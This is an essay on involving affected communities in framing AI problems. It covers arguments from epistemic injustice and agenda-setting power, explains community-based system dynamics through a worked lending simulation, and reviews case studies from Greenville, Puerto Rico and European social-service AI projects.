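Fricker (2007), in *Epistemic Injustice*, describes a kind of wrong that people suffer "in their capacity as a knower". One of its two forms, *testimonial injustice*, occurs when a listener's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credit than they deserve. In one of Fricker's examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood has good evidence that Ripley is involved in her fiancé's disappearance, but her fiancé's father dismisses it as female intuition (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Injustice*).

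*Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when people cannot make an important experience understood because their group has had less than a fair say in shaping the concepts everyone uses. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, gives the example of Carmita Wood, an American woman whom a colleague harassed in the late 1960s. She knew that the treatment was upsetting and demeaning, but had no name for it. She joined a group of women who compared their experiences, came up with the term "sexual harassment" and pressed for its general use.

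This provides a further argument for involving people in problem formulation:

1. It wrongs people to discount what they know out of prejudice, or to shut them out of shaping the concepts that others use to describe their lives.
2. Developers who frame a problem decide whose evidence counts and which categories the system will use.
3. Developers should therefore give affected people's evidence the credit it deserves and let them help to shape the categories.

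Fricker's account also explains why the first women to describe a harm may sound confused without being wrong. Wood came to understand her experience by discussing it with people who had been through something similar. A developer who interviews each person only once and briefly might miss what they could have worked out together.

The argument applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. CarCorp's staff ignored borrowers, but apparently because dealers were the paying customers. Nothing in Passi and Barocas's account suggests that the staff thought borrowers unreliable. The charge of injustice is much stronger when prejudice is the reason nobody asks the people affected. Developers owe speakers a fair assessment of their claims, but they do no injustice by rejecting a claim that good evidence contradicts.

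A gap in a database is not always a hermeneutical injustice either. Fricker discusses an educated middle-class man in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who tries to report a stalker and finds that the police form has no box for it. He fully understands his situation and could explain it to almost anyone else. Fricker treats this as the mildest possible case because he doesn't belong to a group that generally lacks influence over shared concepts. County records may likewise omit assaults on people who sleep outside. Everyone knows what an assault is, so the county would first need to find a better source of data.

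Prejudice keeps developers ignorant. Fricker points out that a prejudiced listener misses doubts, questions and stray evidence as well as facts. A team choosing a proxy needs those doubts, questions and clues because nobody yet knows which facts will matter. Styles and colleagues want teams to ask who is close enough to see a harm early, whom the institution believes and when those people get to intervene. Measure is piloting the approach with 13 community-led organisations, which use it to check AI-written problem statements for stereotypes and omissions, but the results are not yet complete.

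### Who sets the question

The argument from power starts from the idea that people can control a decision without making it:

1. Whoever frames the problem determines which outcomes are possible or likely.
2. They therefore hold power over the people affected, even if others make every later choice.
3. People should share in power that others hold over them.
4. Affected people should therefore share in framing the problem.

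Some of the evidence comes from research on voting. Suppose three equal groups of shelter residents have to choose a single target for a housing tool, and rank the options like this:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jail bookings | Hospital stays | Homelessness |
| B | Hospital stays | Homelessness | Jail bookings |
| C | Homelessness | Jail bookings | Hospital stays |

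Of three groups choosing an AI system's target, two prefer jail bookings to hospital stays, two prefer hospital stays to homelessness, and two prefer homelessness to jail bookings. A chair who wants jail bookings to win can put hospital stays against homelessness first. Hospital stays win that vote and then lose to jail bookings. By changing the order of the votes, the chair can make either of the other targets win without anyone changing their opinion.

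*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a real case of this kind. The researchers belonged to a large flying club that was to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at one meeting. There were a few hundred options, and members disagreed strongly about them. The researchers had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some circumstances it seems possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

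Voters can limit the chair's power by voting strategically. If group B sees what the chair is doing, it can vote for homelessness in the first round, although it prefers hospital stays. Homelessness then wins both votes, and B avoids its last choice. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, theorists have found that an agenda-setter is close to a dictator when everyone votes sincerely but has much less power when people vote strategically. The article adds that agenda-setters regain some of that power when they can use the full range of agendas that parliamentary practice allows.

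Developers who frame a problem have an advantage over the chair because they decide which options appear. If the county offered only jail, hospital and homelessness as options, no vote could have produced a ranking by waiting time. The health-risk study also supports the argument, since changing only the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. Still, "control" overstates the developers' influence, because the outcome also depended on the threshold and the number of places, which hospitals chose.

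It may also be hard to say who holds the power. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz called the ability to keep issues off the agenda the "second face" of power. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that their account fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how institutions work. CarCorp looks like a case of general bias. The available data, the law on credit scores and the dealers' silence mostly determined how the company framed the problem, without anyone there conspiring against borrowers. A borrower who joined the discussions would have met the same obstacles. Sharing power over the question may therefore require paying for new data as well as including affected people in meetings.

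Participation can strengthen the people who already hold power. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial administrators in Africa in the 1920s enforced their rule through local chiefs, which gave it an appearance of consent. A city determined to buy a policing tool could use a residents' panel in a similar way. If the panel improves the tool's target, it may also make it harder to argue that the tool should not exist.

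The best reply is that participants must be able to refuse. Birhane and colleagues count refusal as a form of participation, and describe a Māori community in New Zealand that recorded and labelled 300 hours of its language and then kept the recordings from outside companies. The community could refuse because it held something the companies wanted. People applying for housing have no such leverage, so their refusal would have an effect only if the county had agreed beforehand to accept it. If an organiser won't agree, people who oppose the system may do better to campaign against it from outside.

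### Listening or sharing the decision

The argument from knowledge requires only that developers listen well to affected people before choosing the target, and then act on what they learn. Giving affected people a share in the decision becomes useful when developers have a reason to ignore inconvenient answers, as a company selling a cost-saving tool might. Under Fricker's argument, developers must also assess people's evidence without prejudice and let them help to create the categories, but developers can do both and still make the final choice.

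Goodin's version of the democratic argument gives affected people a vote, so it requires that they share in the decision. The weakest versions that Fung and Gray describe require only a duty to consider affected people's interests. The argument from power allows less compromise, because someone who listens carefully and then frames the problem alone has kept all the power to frame it.

The arguments similarly lead to different judgments of the repaired health-risk algorithm. The new target removed most of the racial gap, which could satisfy someone who cares only about getting the facts right, but not someone who accepts the strong form of the democratic argument, because the target still weighs patients' health against the cost of their care and patients had no vote on that balance.

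## How does community-based system dynamics work?

In community-based system dynamics (CBSD), people who live with a problem set out what they think causes it, first as a diagram and sometimes as a computer simulation. Public health and social work researchers were already using CBSD when Martin and colleagues proposed, in a workshop paper, that machine-learning developers use it with the people affected by a problem to build a shared theory of that problem.

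The underlying technique, system dynamics, dates from the 1950s, when the engineer Jay Forrester investigated why companies' inventories and orders kept swinging up and down. Managers were causing the swings because they didn't allow for the effects of their earlier decisions. Forrester later modelled the growth and decline of cities, and critics complained that the model reflected its makers' view of urban life and neglected the views of city residents. According to Martin and colleagues, those complaints led to group model building, in which participants draw and revise a shared causal model in facilitated sessions.

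In *Introduction to Community-Based System Dynamics*, Hovmand (2014) gives a more political reason for involving people. Forrester had come to think that no leader can reverse an entrenched policy until the public supports the change, and Hovmand saw CBSD as a way to build that support. But winning residents over is a different aim from learning from them, which requires letting them overturn the model. A modeller who already favours a policy may hope that they don't.

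### Feedback, delay and accumulation

Feedback occurs when the results of an action change the conditions that prompted it. Hovmand gives the example of a fishing fleet whose income is falling because there are fewer fish. The owners buy more boats to restore their income, but the extra boats deplete the fish faster. Income falls again, making still more boats seem necessary. The owners are right that more boats can catch more fish this year, but they overlook the effect on the fish population.

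A *causal loop diagram* shows variables joined by arrows, each marked with a plus or minus sign called its *polarity*. A plus sign means that the two variables move in the same direction if nothing else changes, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. An arrow from unemployment to debt would have a plus sign, even though the effect is harmful, because polarity describes only the direction of change.

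Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified lending system. If a group's average credit score rises, it receives more loans and has more borrowers. More borrowers make more payments, which raise the score again. This is a *reinforcing loop*, because a change leads to further change in the same direction. Lower scores can likewise lead to fewer loans, fewer payments and still lower scores. But more borrowers also means more defaults, which lower the score and reduce later lending. This is a *balancing loop*, because it counteracts the original change.

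According to *Using qualitative system dynamics modeling to understand overdose bystander behavior* (Thompson, Sabounchi and colleagues, 2024), a loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number.

Two short parallel lines across an arrow mark a *delay*. In the lending diagram, they show that repayments take time to improve a score. Delays make feedback easy to misjudge. Suppose a lender relaxes its rules and reviews the results after three months. Few of the new borrowers will have had time to default, so the policy will look safer than it is, and the lender may relax the rules further just before the losses arrive.

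A causal loop diagram does not distinguish things that build up from the rates at which they change. A *stock and flow diagram* does. A *stock* is an accumulation, like the water in a bath, and *flows* fill or drain it, like the tap and the plughole. In Martin and colleagues' version of the lending system, the borrowers are a stock:

borrowers now = borrowers at the start + loans granted since then − loans paid off − defaults

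They calculate the yearly number of people paying off a loan as the number of borrowers times the probability of repayment, divided by the average length of a loan. With 1,000 borrowers, an 80% chance of repayment and five-year loans, 160 people pay off a loan each year. Once a modeller has written a rule like this for every flow, a computer can work out how the stocks will change.

Flows at the edges of the diagram begin or end in small clouds, which stand for everything outside the model. In the lending diagram, people who default flow into a cloud and have no further effect on the model. This may be enough for a lender, but a borrower knows that their life continues after a default and that relatives may have to help with the debt. Modellers encourage one another to "challenge the clouds", and participants who have lived through what the diagram leaves out are well placed to do so.

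### From a complaint to a diagram

Suppose a lender wants an AI model to help it decide which loans to approve, and invites borrowers and rejected applicants to help frame the problem.

The lender and the borrowers would begin by choosing the problem. The lender might propose its losses from default, while the borrowers might be more concerned that a bad credit score never seems to recover. System dynamics models a problem, not a whole system, so this choice determines what else belongs in the model. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2023) describes a group that was offered the accuracy of a diagnostic algorithm as its problem but chose the share of sick people who get effective treatment instead.

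Participants then draw a line graph of the problem over time, showing how it has changed so far, how they hope it will go and how they fear it will go. Modellers call this the *reference mode*. Participants don't need data to draw one, and Martin and colleagues warn against choosing a variable just because figures for it exist. The drawings can also expose disagreements that would stay hidden in conversation. Two borrowers may both say being refused a loan damages people's credit, but one may draw a sudden drop and the other a slow decline over ten years, which suggests they have different causes in mind.

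Next the group lists variables that might explain the line. A variable has to be able to rise or fall, so a facilitator might turn "the banks" into "share of applications refused". Rewording like this can replace a participant's idea with the facilitator's. For *Mapping the Dynamic Complexity of Sexual and Gender Minority Healthcare Disparities* (2024), Gillani, Prince and colleagues ran sessions with 27 people from an LGBT centre in the American Midwest and took care to keep their language. One factor in the combined diagram is "emotional and psychological violence". If the researchers had called it "patient dissatisfaction", readers would probably have looked for a different remedy.

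The group then links the variables, discussing each arrow and its sign while a modeller draws. In workshops about Connecticut laws that protect people who help someone during an overdose, Thompson and colleagues gave each of their first three groups a small "seed model" to build on. A seed saves a lot of explaining but also hints at the kind of answer the organisers expect. Gillani and colleagues used solid arrows for links that participants had stated and dotted arrows for links that participants had implied and later confirmed, so readers can see where the researchers had to interpret. Between sessions, the researchers reviewed the recordings and revised the diagrams. They then took the diagrams back to the participants, who kept changing them until satisfied.

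Participants can be satisfied with a diagram that is wrong about the world. *Long drives and red tape*, which maps rural veterans' access to primary care, explains that "causal" in these diagrams describes how people understand a link and does not imply a formal causal inference.

The group finds loops by following the arrows from a variable until they lead back to it. In Connecticut, health experts met in one group, police and other first responders in another, and harm reduction workers and people who had experienced or witnessed an overdose in a third. The organisers kept the groups apart at first so that everyone could speak freely. Later they merged the diagrams by treating similar ideas as a single variable, and the simplified result had eight reinforcing loops and seven balancing ones. Merging can hide a conflict, for example if police officers take "trust in police" to mean cooperation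 and drug users take it to mean confidence that they won't be arrested. A shared variable then makes the two groups appear to agree.

### Simulating the lender's problem

Even a small diagram is hard to work through mentally when several loops operate at once. A simulation lets people try out changes, which *Exploring the value Australian community leaders see in a system dynamics model* (Crielaard, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes as an advantage over a map of factors and links. *Increasing school attendance and retention in refugee settings* lists quantification as a standard part of group model building. But the Connecticut and LGBT centre workshops did not go beyond diagrams, and *Engaging communities, modeling systems* describes projects on maternal health in Texas that had not yet quantified theirs.

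The lender's group does build a simulation, with invented numbers. It has two groups of 1,000 people, each of whom applies for a loan every year. One group starts with an average credit score, S, of 650, and the other with 560. The number of loans a group receives in a year, L, depends on its score:

L = 2(S − 500)

Each loan adds 0.03 points to the group's average score, because most borrowers repay. In the first year, the higher-scoring group receives 2 × 150 = 300 loans, so its score rises by 0.03 × 300 = 9 points, to 659. Because its score is now higher, it receives 318 loans in the second year, and its score rises by another 9.5 points. The lower-scoring group receives 120 loans in the first year, so its score rises by 3.6 points, to 563.6.

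The amount by which each group's score exceeds 500 grows by 6% a year (0.03 × 2 = 0.06), so after ten years it is 1.79 times as large. The scores are then about 769 and 607. Both have risen, so the lender could present this as good news, but the gap between them has grown from 90 points to 161.

Then a participant points out that nothing in the model happens to people after the lender refuses them. In real life they still have to repair the car, so they borrow somewhere more expensive, fall behind and damage their credit. The group adds the missing link, and the modeller assumes that each refusal takes 0.005 points off the average score. A group has 1,000 − L refusals a year, so the rule becomes:

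yearly change in S = 0.03L − 0.005(1,000 − L)

In the first year, the higher-scoring group gains 9 points from its 300 loans and loses 3.5 from its 700 refusals, so it rises to 655.5. The lower-scoring group gains 3.6 points from 120 loans and loses 4.4 from 880 refusals, so it falls to 559.2. The next year, it receives slightly fewer loans and falls a little faster.

| Year | Higher-scoring group, original model | Lower-scoring group, original model | Higher-scoring group, with refusals | Lower-scoring group, with refusals |
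|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 560 | 650 | 560 |
| 1 | 659 | 564 | 656 | 559 |
| 2 | 669 | 567 | 661 | 558 |
| 5 | 701 | 580 | 682 | 555 |
| 10 | 769 | 607 | 726 | 549 |

A group's score stays level at about 143 loans a year, when the loans add 4.3 points and the 857 refusals subtract 4.3. A group receives 143 loans if its score is about 571, so any group that starts above 571 rises and any group below it falls, even though the lender applies the same rule to every score. The participant's link has created another reinforcing loop, in which a lower score leads to fewer loans, more refusals, more expensive borrowing and a still lower score.

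The simulation assumes that the participant is right about the link and the modeller is right about its size, but it doesn't test either assumption. If each refusal lowered the score by 0.004 points instead of 0.005, the lower-scoring group would rise to 561 instead of falling to 549. Hovmand argues that the structure of the loops usually matters more than the strength of each link. In this example, the structure explains why the groups move apart, but whether the lower-scoring group rises or falls depends on a difference of 0.001 points per refusal. Modellers therefore rerun a simulation with a range of plausible values, and when the answer changes within that range, the team needs better data.

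The rules also stop making sense in year 28, when the lower-scoring group would drop below 500 and receive a negative number of loans.

Participants can easily lose control of the model when somebody turns their diagram into equations. Hovmand warns that a community may believe its diagram has informed a policy when officials have relied on a simulation only loosely related to it. In the worst case, people can cite the community's participation to defend the status quo. The lender's modeller could reduce this risk by putting each equation into words, such as "every refusal takes a little off the average", and asking whether anyone objects.

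### Choosing what to change

Participants can now compare remedies. Suppose a credit union offers small, cheap loans to people the lender has refused, and this halves the damage from each refusal. The break-even score drops from 571 to about 538, and the lower-scoring group rises to about 579 in ten years. A lender working alone might not have thought of this remedy, because it helps people who never become the lender's customers.

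Martin and colleagues used their lending model to compare two ways a lender might increase both profits and lending. It could halve the credit score it requires or give people with lower scores longer to repay. They simulated 20 years, with each change starting in year 10, for one group with an 80% chance of paying off a loan and another with a 60% chance. The lender's profits were almost the same either way. With the lower requirement, scores rose in the group that was more likely to repay, but the other group fell further behind because its extra loans led to many defaults. With longer loans, scores rose in both groups, especially in the one less likely to repay.

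A lender that looked only at profits would have had no reason to prefer longer loans. But the example is weaker evidence against the lower requirement than it first appears, because the gap in this model would have widened anyway. Scores followed nearly the same paths when the lender changed nothing.

A group may include fewer kinds of people by the time it chooses between remedies. Participants in the Connecticut workshops identified 64 possible policies, and those at a final session narrowed them to nine priorities. The organisers invited everyone who had attended before, but the 12 people who came were all professionals in harm reduction, public health or health care. The police took no part in the ranking, and it seems that people who had joined only because of their own experience of an overdose didn't either.

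### Who runs the sessions

In *Teamwork in Group Model Building*, Richardson and Andersen recommend dividing the work among five people. They came to this view after Richardson tried to do most of it alone in a project on malpractice insurance and found that explaining a model to people made it harder to draw out what they knew.

- The *facilitator* leads the discussion and draws out what participants know.
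- The *modeller* listens for causes and loops, sketches them, and points out assumptions that nobody has stated.
- The *process coach* watches how people treat one another. It helps if the coach is not a modeller and so notices when jargon is putting people off.
- The *recorder* keeps notes that allow the group to reconstruct its reasoning.
- The *gatekeeper* comes from the organisation that wants the model, and helps to frame the problem and choose the participants.

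In a two-day workshop on foster care in New York State, the modeller spent the first evening turning 12 experts' sketches into a simulation while the facilitator helped the experts agree on numbers. They ran the simulation the next morning. A larger workshop on health-care costs in Vermont, however, produced no working model, and the modellers had to continue working on it outside the workshop.

The gatekeeper's role is awkward for participatory AI. These early projects served government agencies, so it made sense for an insider to frame the problem and invite the experts. If the lender's product manager did the same, the lender would still control which problem the system should solve. A community organisation could appoint its own gatekeeper to share the role.

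AI tools can take over some of the modeller's work. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) tested seven language models on drawing causal loop diagrams. The models passed between 83% and 100% of the tests in which simple sentences about imaginary things stated every link. None passed more than one of the three tests that required them to supply the causes experts consider essential to a real problem. Three tests are few, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the results suggest that software is more useful for drawing what participants describe than for supplying the description. The benchmark does not yet test whether a tool can represent alternative views of a problem, which would matter when borrowers and lenders disagree.

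### Learning to model

In other kinds of group model building, the experts often define the problem, collect what participants know, and take their modeling skills with them when they leave. Hovmand wants those skills to stay in the community. Few communities know any system dynamics at first, so people may begin as sources of information and only later, perhaps after several projects, make decisions about the model. By this standard, a project has failed if participants are no more involved at the end than at the beginning, even if the model is good. Individual participants can change, as long as the community as a whole keeps learning. Hovmand describes high school students in St. Louis who led a day-long workshop after taking part in others over several years.

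This aim suits the argument from power better than a single consultation does. People who can build a model can question a company's model, and they can start with a problem that no company has raised. But learning to model takes time. Martin and colleagues recommend adding group model building to the "sprints" in which companies plan new products, but they warn teams to prepare for a "painstaking journey". A few days might produce a useful diagram but would hardly teach a community to model. Martin and colleagues also leave open how a company with customers all over the world could use the method. *Identifying leverage points to sustain community-engaged research infrastructure in academic systems* notes that system dynamics can take a lot of time and resources and still produce models that nobody can act on.

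### What an AI team could use

Martin and colleagues suggest including the finished diagram in the specification that a company gives its machine-learning developers. The diagram could change what the imaginary lender tries to predict. The lender had planned to predict who would default on its standard loan, but if longer loans help people with low scores, it could instead predict which repayment schedule each applicant could keep up with.

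The diagram could also show the lender which data it is missing. The lender knows what happened to the people it accepted but not to those it refused. The participant's link gives it a reason to find out, perhaps through a survey. Martin and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out a variable because nobody has measured it, since that amounts to assuming it has no effect.

The diagram would also show the team a risk of feedback. If refusals lower people's scores, the lender's model will help create the low scores it later uses to refuse them. The usual accuracy tests would not reveal this, because people with falling scores may well default more often, as the model predicted. The team would have to track refused applicants and decide in advance how far their scores could fall before it withdrew the model.

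Finally, the group might find a reason not to build the model. If the main problem is that people can't borrow cheaply in an emergency, a credit union could help them without predicting anything. The method doesn't require the lender to accept that conclusion.

Martin and colleagues warn that a precise model of a community's weaknesses could help others exploit those weaknesses. For example, a lender that discovered how many of the applicants it rejects turn to expensive credit might start selling them that credit itself.

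### Models without loops

Fairness researchers who want to represent causes often use *structural causal models* instead. Such a model has an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Researchers usually draw it as a *directed acyclic graph*, in which no path of arrows leads back to where it started. In *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) extend the theory to models with loops, but note that many existing results cover only models without them.

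Structural causal models are better suited than causal loop diagrams to checking a causal claim against data. Researchers can use them to work out what would happen if somebody intervened, or what would have happened to a particular person under different circumstances. Causal loop diagrams have no equivalent to the simple rules for reading loop-free graphs, which *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology* describes as a rigorous guide to *confounding*, where a common cause makes one thing seem to affect another.

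*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that a graph without loops can still represent feedback if the same variable appears several times, once for each date. The lending simulation already has this form because this year's score affects this year's loans, which affect next year's score, and no arrow points back in time. Martin and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that system dynamics, unlike structural causal models, comes with established ways for groups to build models together.

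The lender could use both. The participant's claim that refusals damage people's credit is a good hypothesis, but comparing all refused applicants with all accepted ones wouldn't test it, because the refused applicants were probably in more financial trouble to begin with. A loop-free graph would show this problem. The team might then compare applicants just below the lender's cut-off with those just above it, who should be similar in most other ways. If the refused applicants' scores fell further, the team could replace the invented 0.005 with an estimate.

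## What has community-based system dynamics achieved?

The lender's workshops were an invented example. Real workshops can change what participants understand, what a public programme does or how an AI system works, and a project can achieve one of these without the others. There is some evidence that participants learn, and a good example of a programme that changed. Martin and colleagues proposed the method for AI in 2020, but nobody has yet shown that it changed the target or training data of a deployed AI system, or led anyone to decide against building one.

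### What people learned

Puerto Rico imports more than 85% of its food. In March 2023, 22 people from food production, retail, government, universities and civil society spent four hours in San Juan mapping what stops Puerto Ricans from getting healthy, affordable food as the climate changes. Three small groups each drew a causal loop diagram, and the organisers merged these into one with six connected parts (Colón-Ramos, Guerra Uccelli and colleagues, 2025, *Structures and systems that promote nutrition security and climate adaptation*). In one part, farmers with thin profit margins turn to cheap conventional methods, which wear out the soil and raise their costs later, until many farms fail.

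Thirteen participants attended online sessions to check the merged diagram. They found it too complicated and said stocks and flows would make it easier to follow, so the organisers redrew it.

Colón-Ramos and colleagues conclude that the project deepened participants' shared understanding. This is plausible, and they cite research by Rouwette and others suggesting that group model building can change how people think about a problem and make them more likely to commit to act on it. But they did not test participants' understanding before and after the workshop, and they acknowledge that they gathered no information on what participants did next. The diagram shows what the group agreed on that day, but not how much of it was new to them or how long the agreement lasted.

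Researchers can also learn from participants. Gillani and colleagues held separate online sessions for older adults, young adults, transgender and gender-diverse people, and staff at the LGBT centre. All four groups described institutions treating their identities as a disorder, but young adults feared conversion therapy, older adults described discrimination by doctors, and staff emphasised discrimination in law. The combined diagram reduces these to one variable, "pathologization", so the differences are visible only in the separate diagrams. A developer planning to predict which patients would miss appointments could learn from either the combined or the separate diagrams that some people stay away because of how health workers have treated them.

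Participants' suggestions are often more modest than their diagrams. Most ideas in Puerto Rico were about sharing information and working together across sectors. Colón-Ramos and colleagues cite a review of 12 North American obesity studies in which only 2% of recommendations addressed the beliefs and values behind the system. If groups discussing AI behave similarly, they may suggest better data or clearer explanations more often than they question a system's goal.

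### A coalition that changed its priorities

The best evidence that community-based system dynamics has changed a programme comes from Greenville County, South Carolina, where 36% of the second- and fifth-grade children in a survey were overweight or obese. *Implementing a stakeholder-driven community diffusion-informed intervention to create healthier, more equitable systems* (Calancie, Fair and colleagues, 2023) describes LiveWell Greenville, a local health coalition that had spent years helping schools, churches and businesses improve their food and exercise policies. The coalition couldn't afford to help every organisation one at a time.

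Nineteen people from ten sectors met six times between October 2019 and July 2020 to map the causes of childhood obesity. They received a stipend for 30 to 50 hours of work. The coalition then adopted three new priorities: reducing food insecurity, giving residents more power in its decisions, and campaigning for policy changes. It also used the map to prepare a bid for federal pandemic relief money, which included funding for cold storage in areas of high need, and won $1.2 million.

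Three other groups connected with the coalition also took up the method, including a church-based committee on race relations that mapped the causes of racial inequality and then campaigned for easier access to food benefits. The coalition's director began helping other organisations in the county to use it. People in Greenville kept using the skills on problems they had chosen themselves, which is close to what Hovmand hoped for.

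The method's own contribution is harder to establish. The coalition had already decided in 2019 that it needed a new approach, and the pandemic then made hunger more urgent and made the money available. Staff credited the modelling with the shift in priorities, but the coalition's director is one of the study's authors, and the study had no comparison group. The coalition had seven paid staff and ten years of successful projects, so it might have won the grant anyway. The study does not show that children's health improved. A randomised trial could help separate the method's effects from those of a capable organisation, and Calancie and colleagues mention one on child obesity by a group that had used a similar approach in Australia.

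The organisers had mostly chosen influential people, such as executive directors and pastors. These leaders were too far from daily work to do much about the priorities they had set, and the coalition says it would choose a broader mix next time. It has since set up a board of residents to guide its work on food. Greenville shows that a group of local leaders can use the method to redirect a programme, but it is weaker evidence that the people most affected can.

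In *System dynamics modeling in public health*, Jinnett, Lounsbury and colleagues (2025) introduce a more recent collection of studies and insist that the models are tools for making decisions, not academic exercises. They describe what the community-built models are meant to support, but give no example of a model that has changed a programme.

### Projects about AI

Kuhlberg and colleagues came closest to trying what Martin and colleagues had proposed. Their project on racial bias in diagnostic algorithms grew out of a conference workshop for 70 people, but only eight people joined the four monthly video calls that followed. Each call had between two and six of them, plus the three organisers. The organisers' early models dealt with training data and accuracy, which prompted the question "Where are the people?" The group added trust in medical care and memories of deaths that people blamed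 on bad care.

The organisers then simulated 20 years for Black and white Americans. A campaign that increased screening by 15% raised the share of Black Americans who got effective treatment by only about 2%, because it did nothing about missed diagnoses or access to care.

The most useful result is that patients' distrust of doctors can hide an algorithm's mistakes. In the simulation, doctors discover a missed diagnosis only if the patient gets worse and comes back, and people who distrust doctors are less likely to come back. Suppose an algorithm misses 20 out of 100 sick Black patients and 15 out of 100 sick white patients. If 8 of the missed Black patients and 12 of the missed white patients come back, the records will show fewer mistakes for Black patients, although the algorithm made more.

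This reduced the benefit of a rule the organisers tested, under which developers kept collecting training data from each group until the algorithm seemed accurate enough for that group. Developers stopped too early for Black patients. The share of people who got effective treatment still rose, but it rose more under a rule that used average accuracy across both groups. Checking each group separately is common advice in fairness research, so developers would benefit from knowing when it can mislead them.

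But the simulation did not represent a particular disease or a real algorithm, so the group could not change an algorithm's target, its dataset or the decision to build it. Kuhlberg and colleagues leave the proxies and decision rules of real algorithms to future work.

*Participatory Modelling and Simulation to Improve AI-based Public Social Services*, edited by Ahrweiler and Gilbert (2026), presents work from AI FORA, a larger project that studied how nine countries decide who receives social services and how AI might help. Its researchers mostly used a related method, agent-based modelling, which simulates individual people following rules, whereas system dynamics usually tracks totals and averages. They planned to turn each model into a game, let people change the rules, and train an AI system on the result.

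In Catalonia, social workers use a tool that scores how well a person copes in 13 areas of life. At a workshop in May 2023, players in a game divided a limited budget among fictional applicants with complex needs. Social workers using the same tool reached different decisions about identical applicants, and they noticed it left out some criteria they used routinely. The players voted on changes to the rules, and the researchers used the new rules to train a neural network on an artificial population.

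Here, participants did influence what an AI model learned to predict. But the network was only a demonstration, and the project worked mostly with the network's intended users, social workers and officials, rather than with the people applying for help. In the published example, most applicants' needs got worse under the old rules and improved under the new ones. That is weak evidence for the new rules, because the game is built on the assumption that support reduces a person's needs and refusal increases them. The game can show which rules reach more simulated applicants, but not whether anyone in Catalonia would be better off.

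Ahrweiler and Gilbert compare the Spanish work with two other cases. In Estonia, the researchers had few details of the employment service's real algorithm and little access to the people who worked with it, so university students played the game instead. In Germany, the team built a model of the asylum process but never used it for a game. Neither case changed a real system's target or data.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a tool that a Dutch city already uses to help caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The tool applies legal rules and makes no predictions, so it has no target variable to change. Six people from the city government, ombudsman's offices and campaigning organisations annotated a map of the tool and the bodies that oversee it. No claimants took part. The researchers combined the six maps and used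 them to work out what could go wrong. For example, the city might settle complaints one by one without noticing that the same error lay behind many of them.

This is useful for overseeing a tool, but it came after the city had decided what to build. The ombudsman staff also doubted that a map of the system suited their work, which starts from what happens to a person. One pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

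Developers might one day use community models without running workshops. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) proposes a platform on which they could explore existing models in ordinary language, because system dynamics notation takes a lot of training to read. That would remove an obstacle, but a developer might borrow a diagram from one city for a product used in another, without asking anyone in the second city whether it fits. The platform is still a long-term vision, and the proposal does not show that any AI system has changed.

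### Whose model is it?

Critics can fairly ask how much of a community model comes from the community. In Puerto Rico, participants spent four hours in the workshop, while the organisers met weekly for four months to compare the diagram with transcripts and add links they thought participants had implied. In Kuhlberg and colleagues' project, the three organisers chose the equations and starting values between calls.

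On the Social System Design Lab's *Complex social systems* page, Hovmand replies that modellers should work out "the grammar of a discussion" and leave the sentences to the participants. That is a good aim, but the grammar limits what participants can express. A method that looks for feedback is better suited to describing soil that gets worse every year than to a complaint about one unjust law.

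The best evidence for Hovmand's side is that participants sometimes overrule the organisers. The participants in Kuhlberg and colleagues' group replaced the problem they had been offered, and the Puerto Rican participants got their diagram redrawn. Sessions where participants check the diagram are weaker evidence when they just approve it, since few people will search a large diagram for a missing arrow. A stricter test would be to give two teams of modellers the same recordings and see whether they drew the same loops.

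AI could make it harder to tell which parts of a model came from participants. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model turns people's description of a problem into a formal model. The description can be brief and incomplete because the language model also draws on its own common-sense knowledge. This could save weeks of work, but participants would need to know which parts came from the software. An easy precaution would be to copy Gillani and colleagues, who used dotted arrows to mark links that participants had only implied.

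### Can a shared diagram be wrong?

A group can agree on a causal diagram that is wrong, and agreement may make the mistake harder to notice. Colón-Ramos and colleagues say that their diagram represents the participants' views and isn't meant to be objective. They see a shared account of the problem as a first step towards changing it. That may be enough for a coalition choosing what to work on together, but an AI team that wants to rely on a causal link needs to know whether the link exists.

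Kuhlberg and colleagues' more ambitious defence is that the data researchers would normally use to test a model of racial bias may reflect the same bias, so a model could fail the test because the data are wrong. This is a good reason not to drop a participant's claim just because the records contradict it. But it doesn't make the claim true, so the sensible response is to look for evidence that the bias hasn't affected. For example, if participants say that distrust keeps people away from clinics, researchers could survey people who never go to one.

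Organisers should also look for evidence against the diagram. At the last Greenville meeting, the researchers presented published findings that supported the priorities the group had already ranked. That may have reassured the members, but it would not have helped them find a mistaken priority.

### Guessing the numbers

Simulations need quantities that nobody has measured. In Kuhlberg and colleagues' model, trust in medical care depends partly on the share of remembered experiences that were good. The organisers assumed that people take twice as long to forget a death as to forget a successful treatment, because participants felt that bad experiences stay with people longer.

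The participants guessed that people remember a death for twice as long as a success, and the ratio matters. Suppose a community has eight successful treatments and four deaths a year, and people remember a success for five years and a death for ten. At any time they will remember about 40 successes (8 × 5) and 40 deaths (4 × 10), so half of their memories are good. If they forgot deaths after five years too, they would remember only 20 deaths, and two-thirds of their memories would be good. The guess is reasonable, but nobody knows whether the right ratio is two, one and a half or five. Kuhlberg and colleagues accept that their results are sensitive to how they modelled trust.

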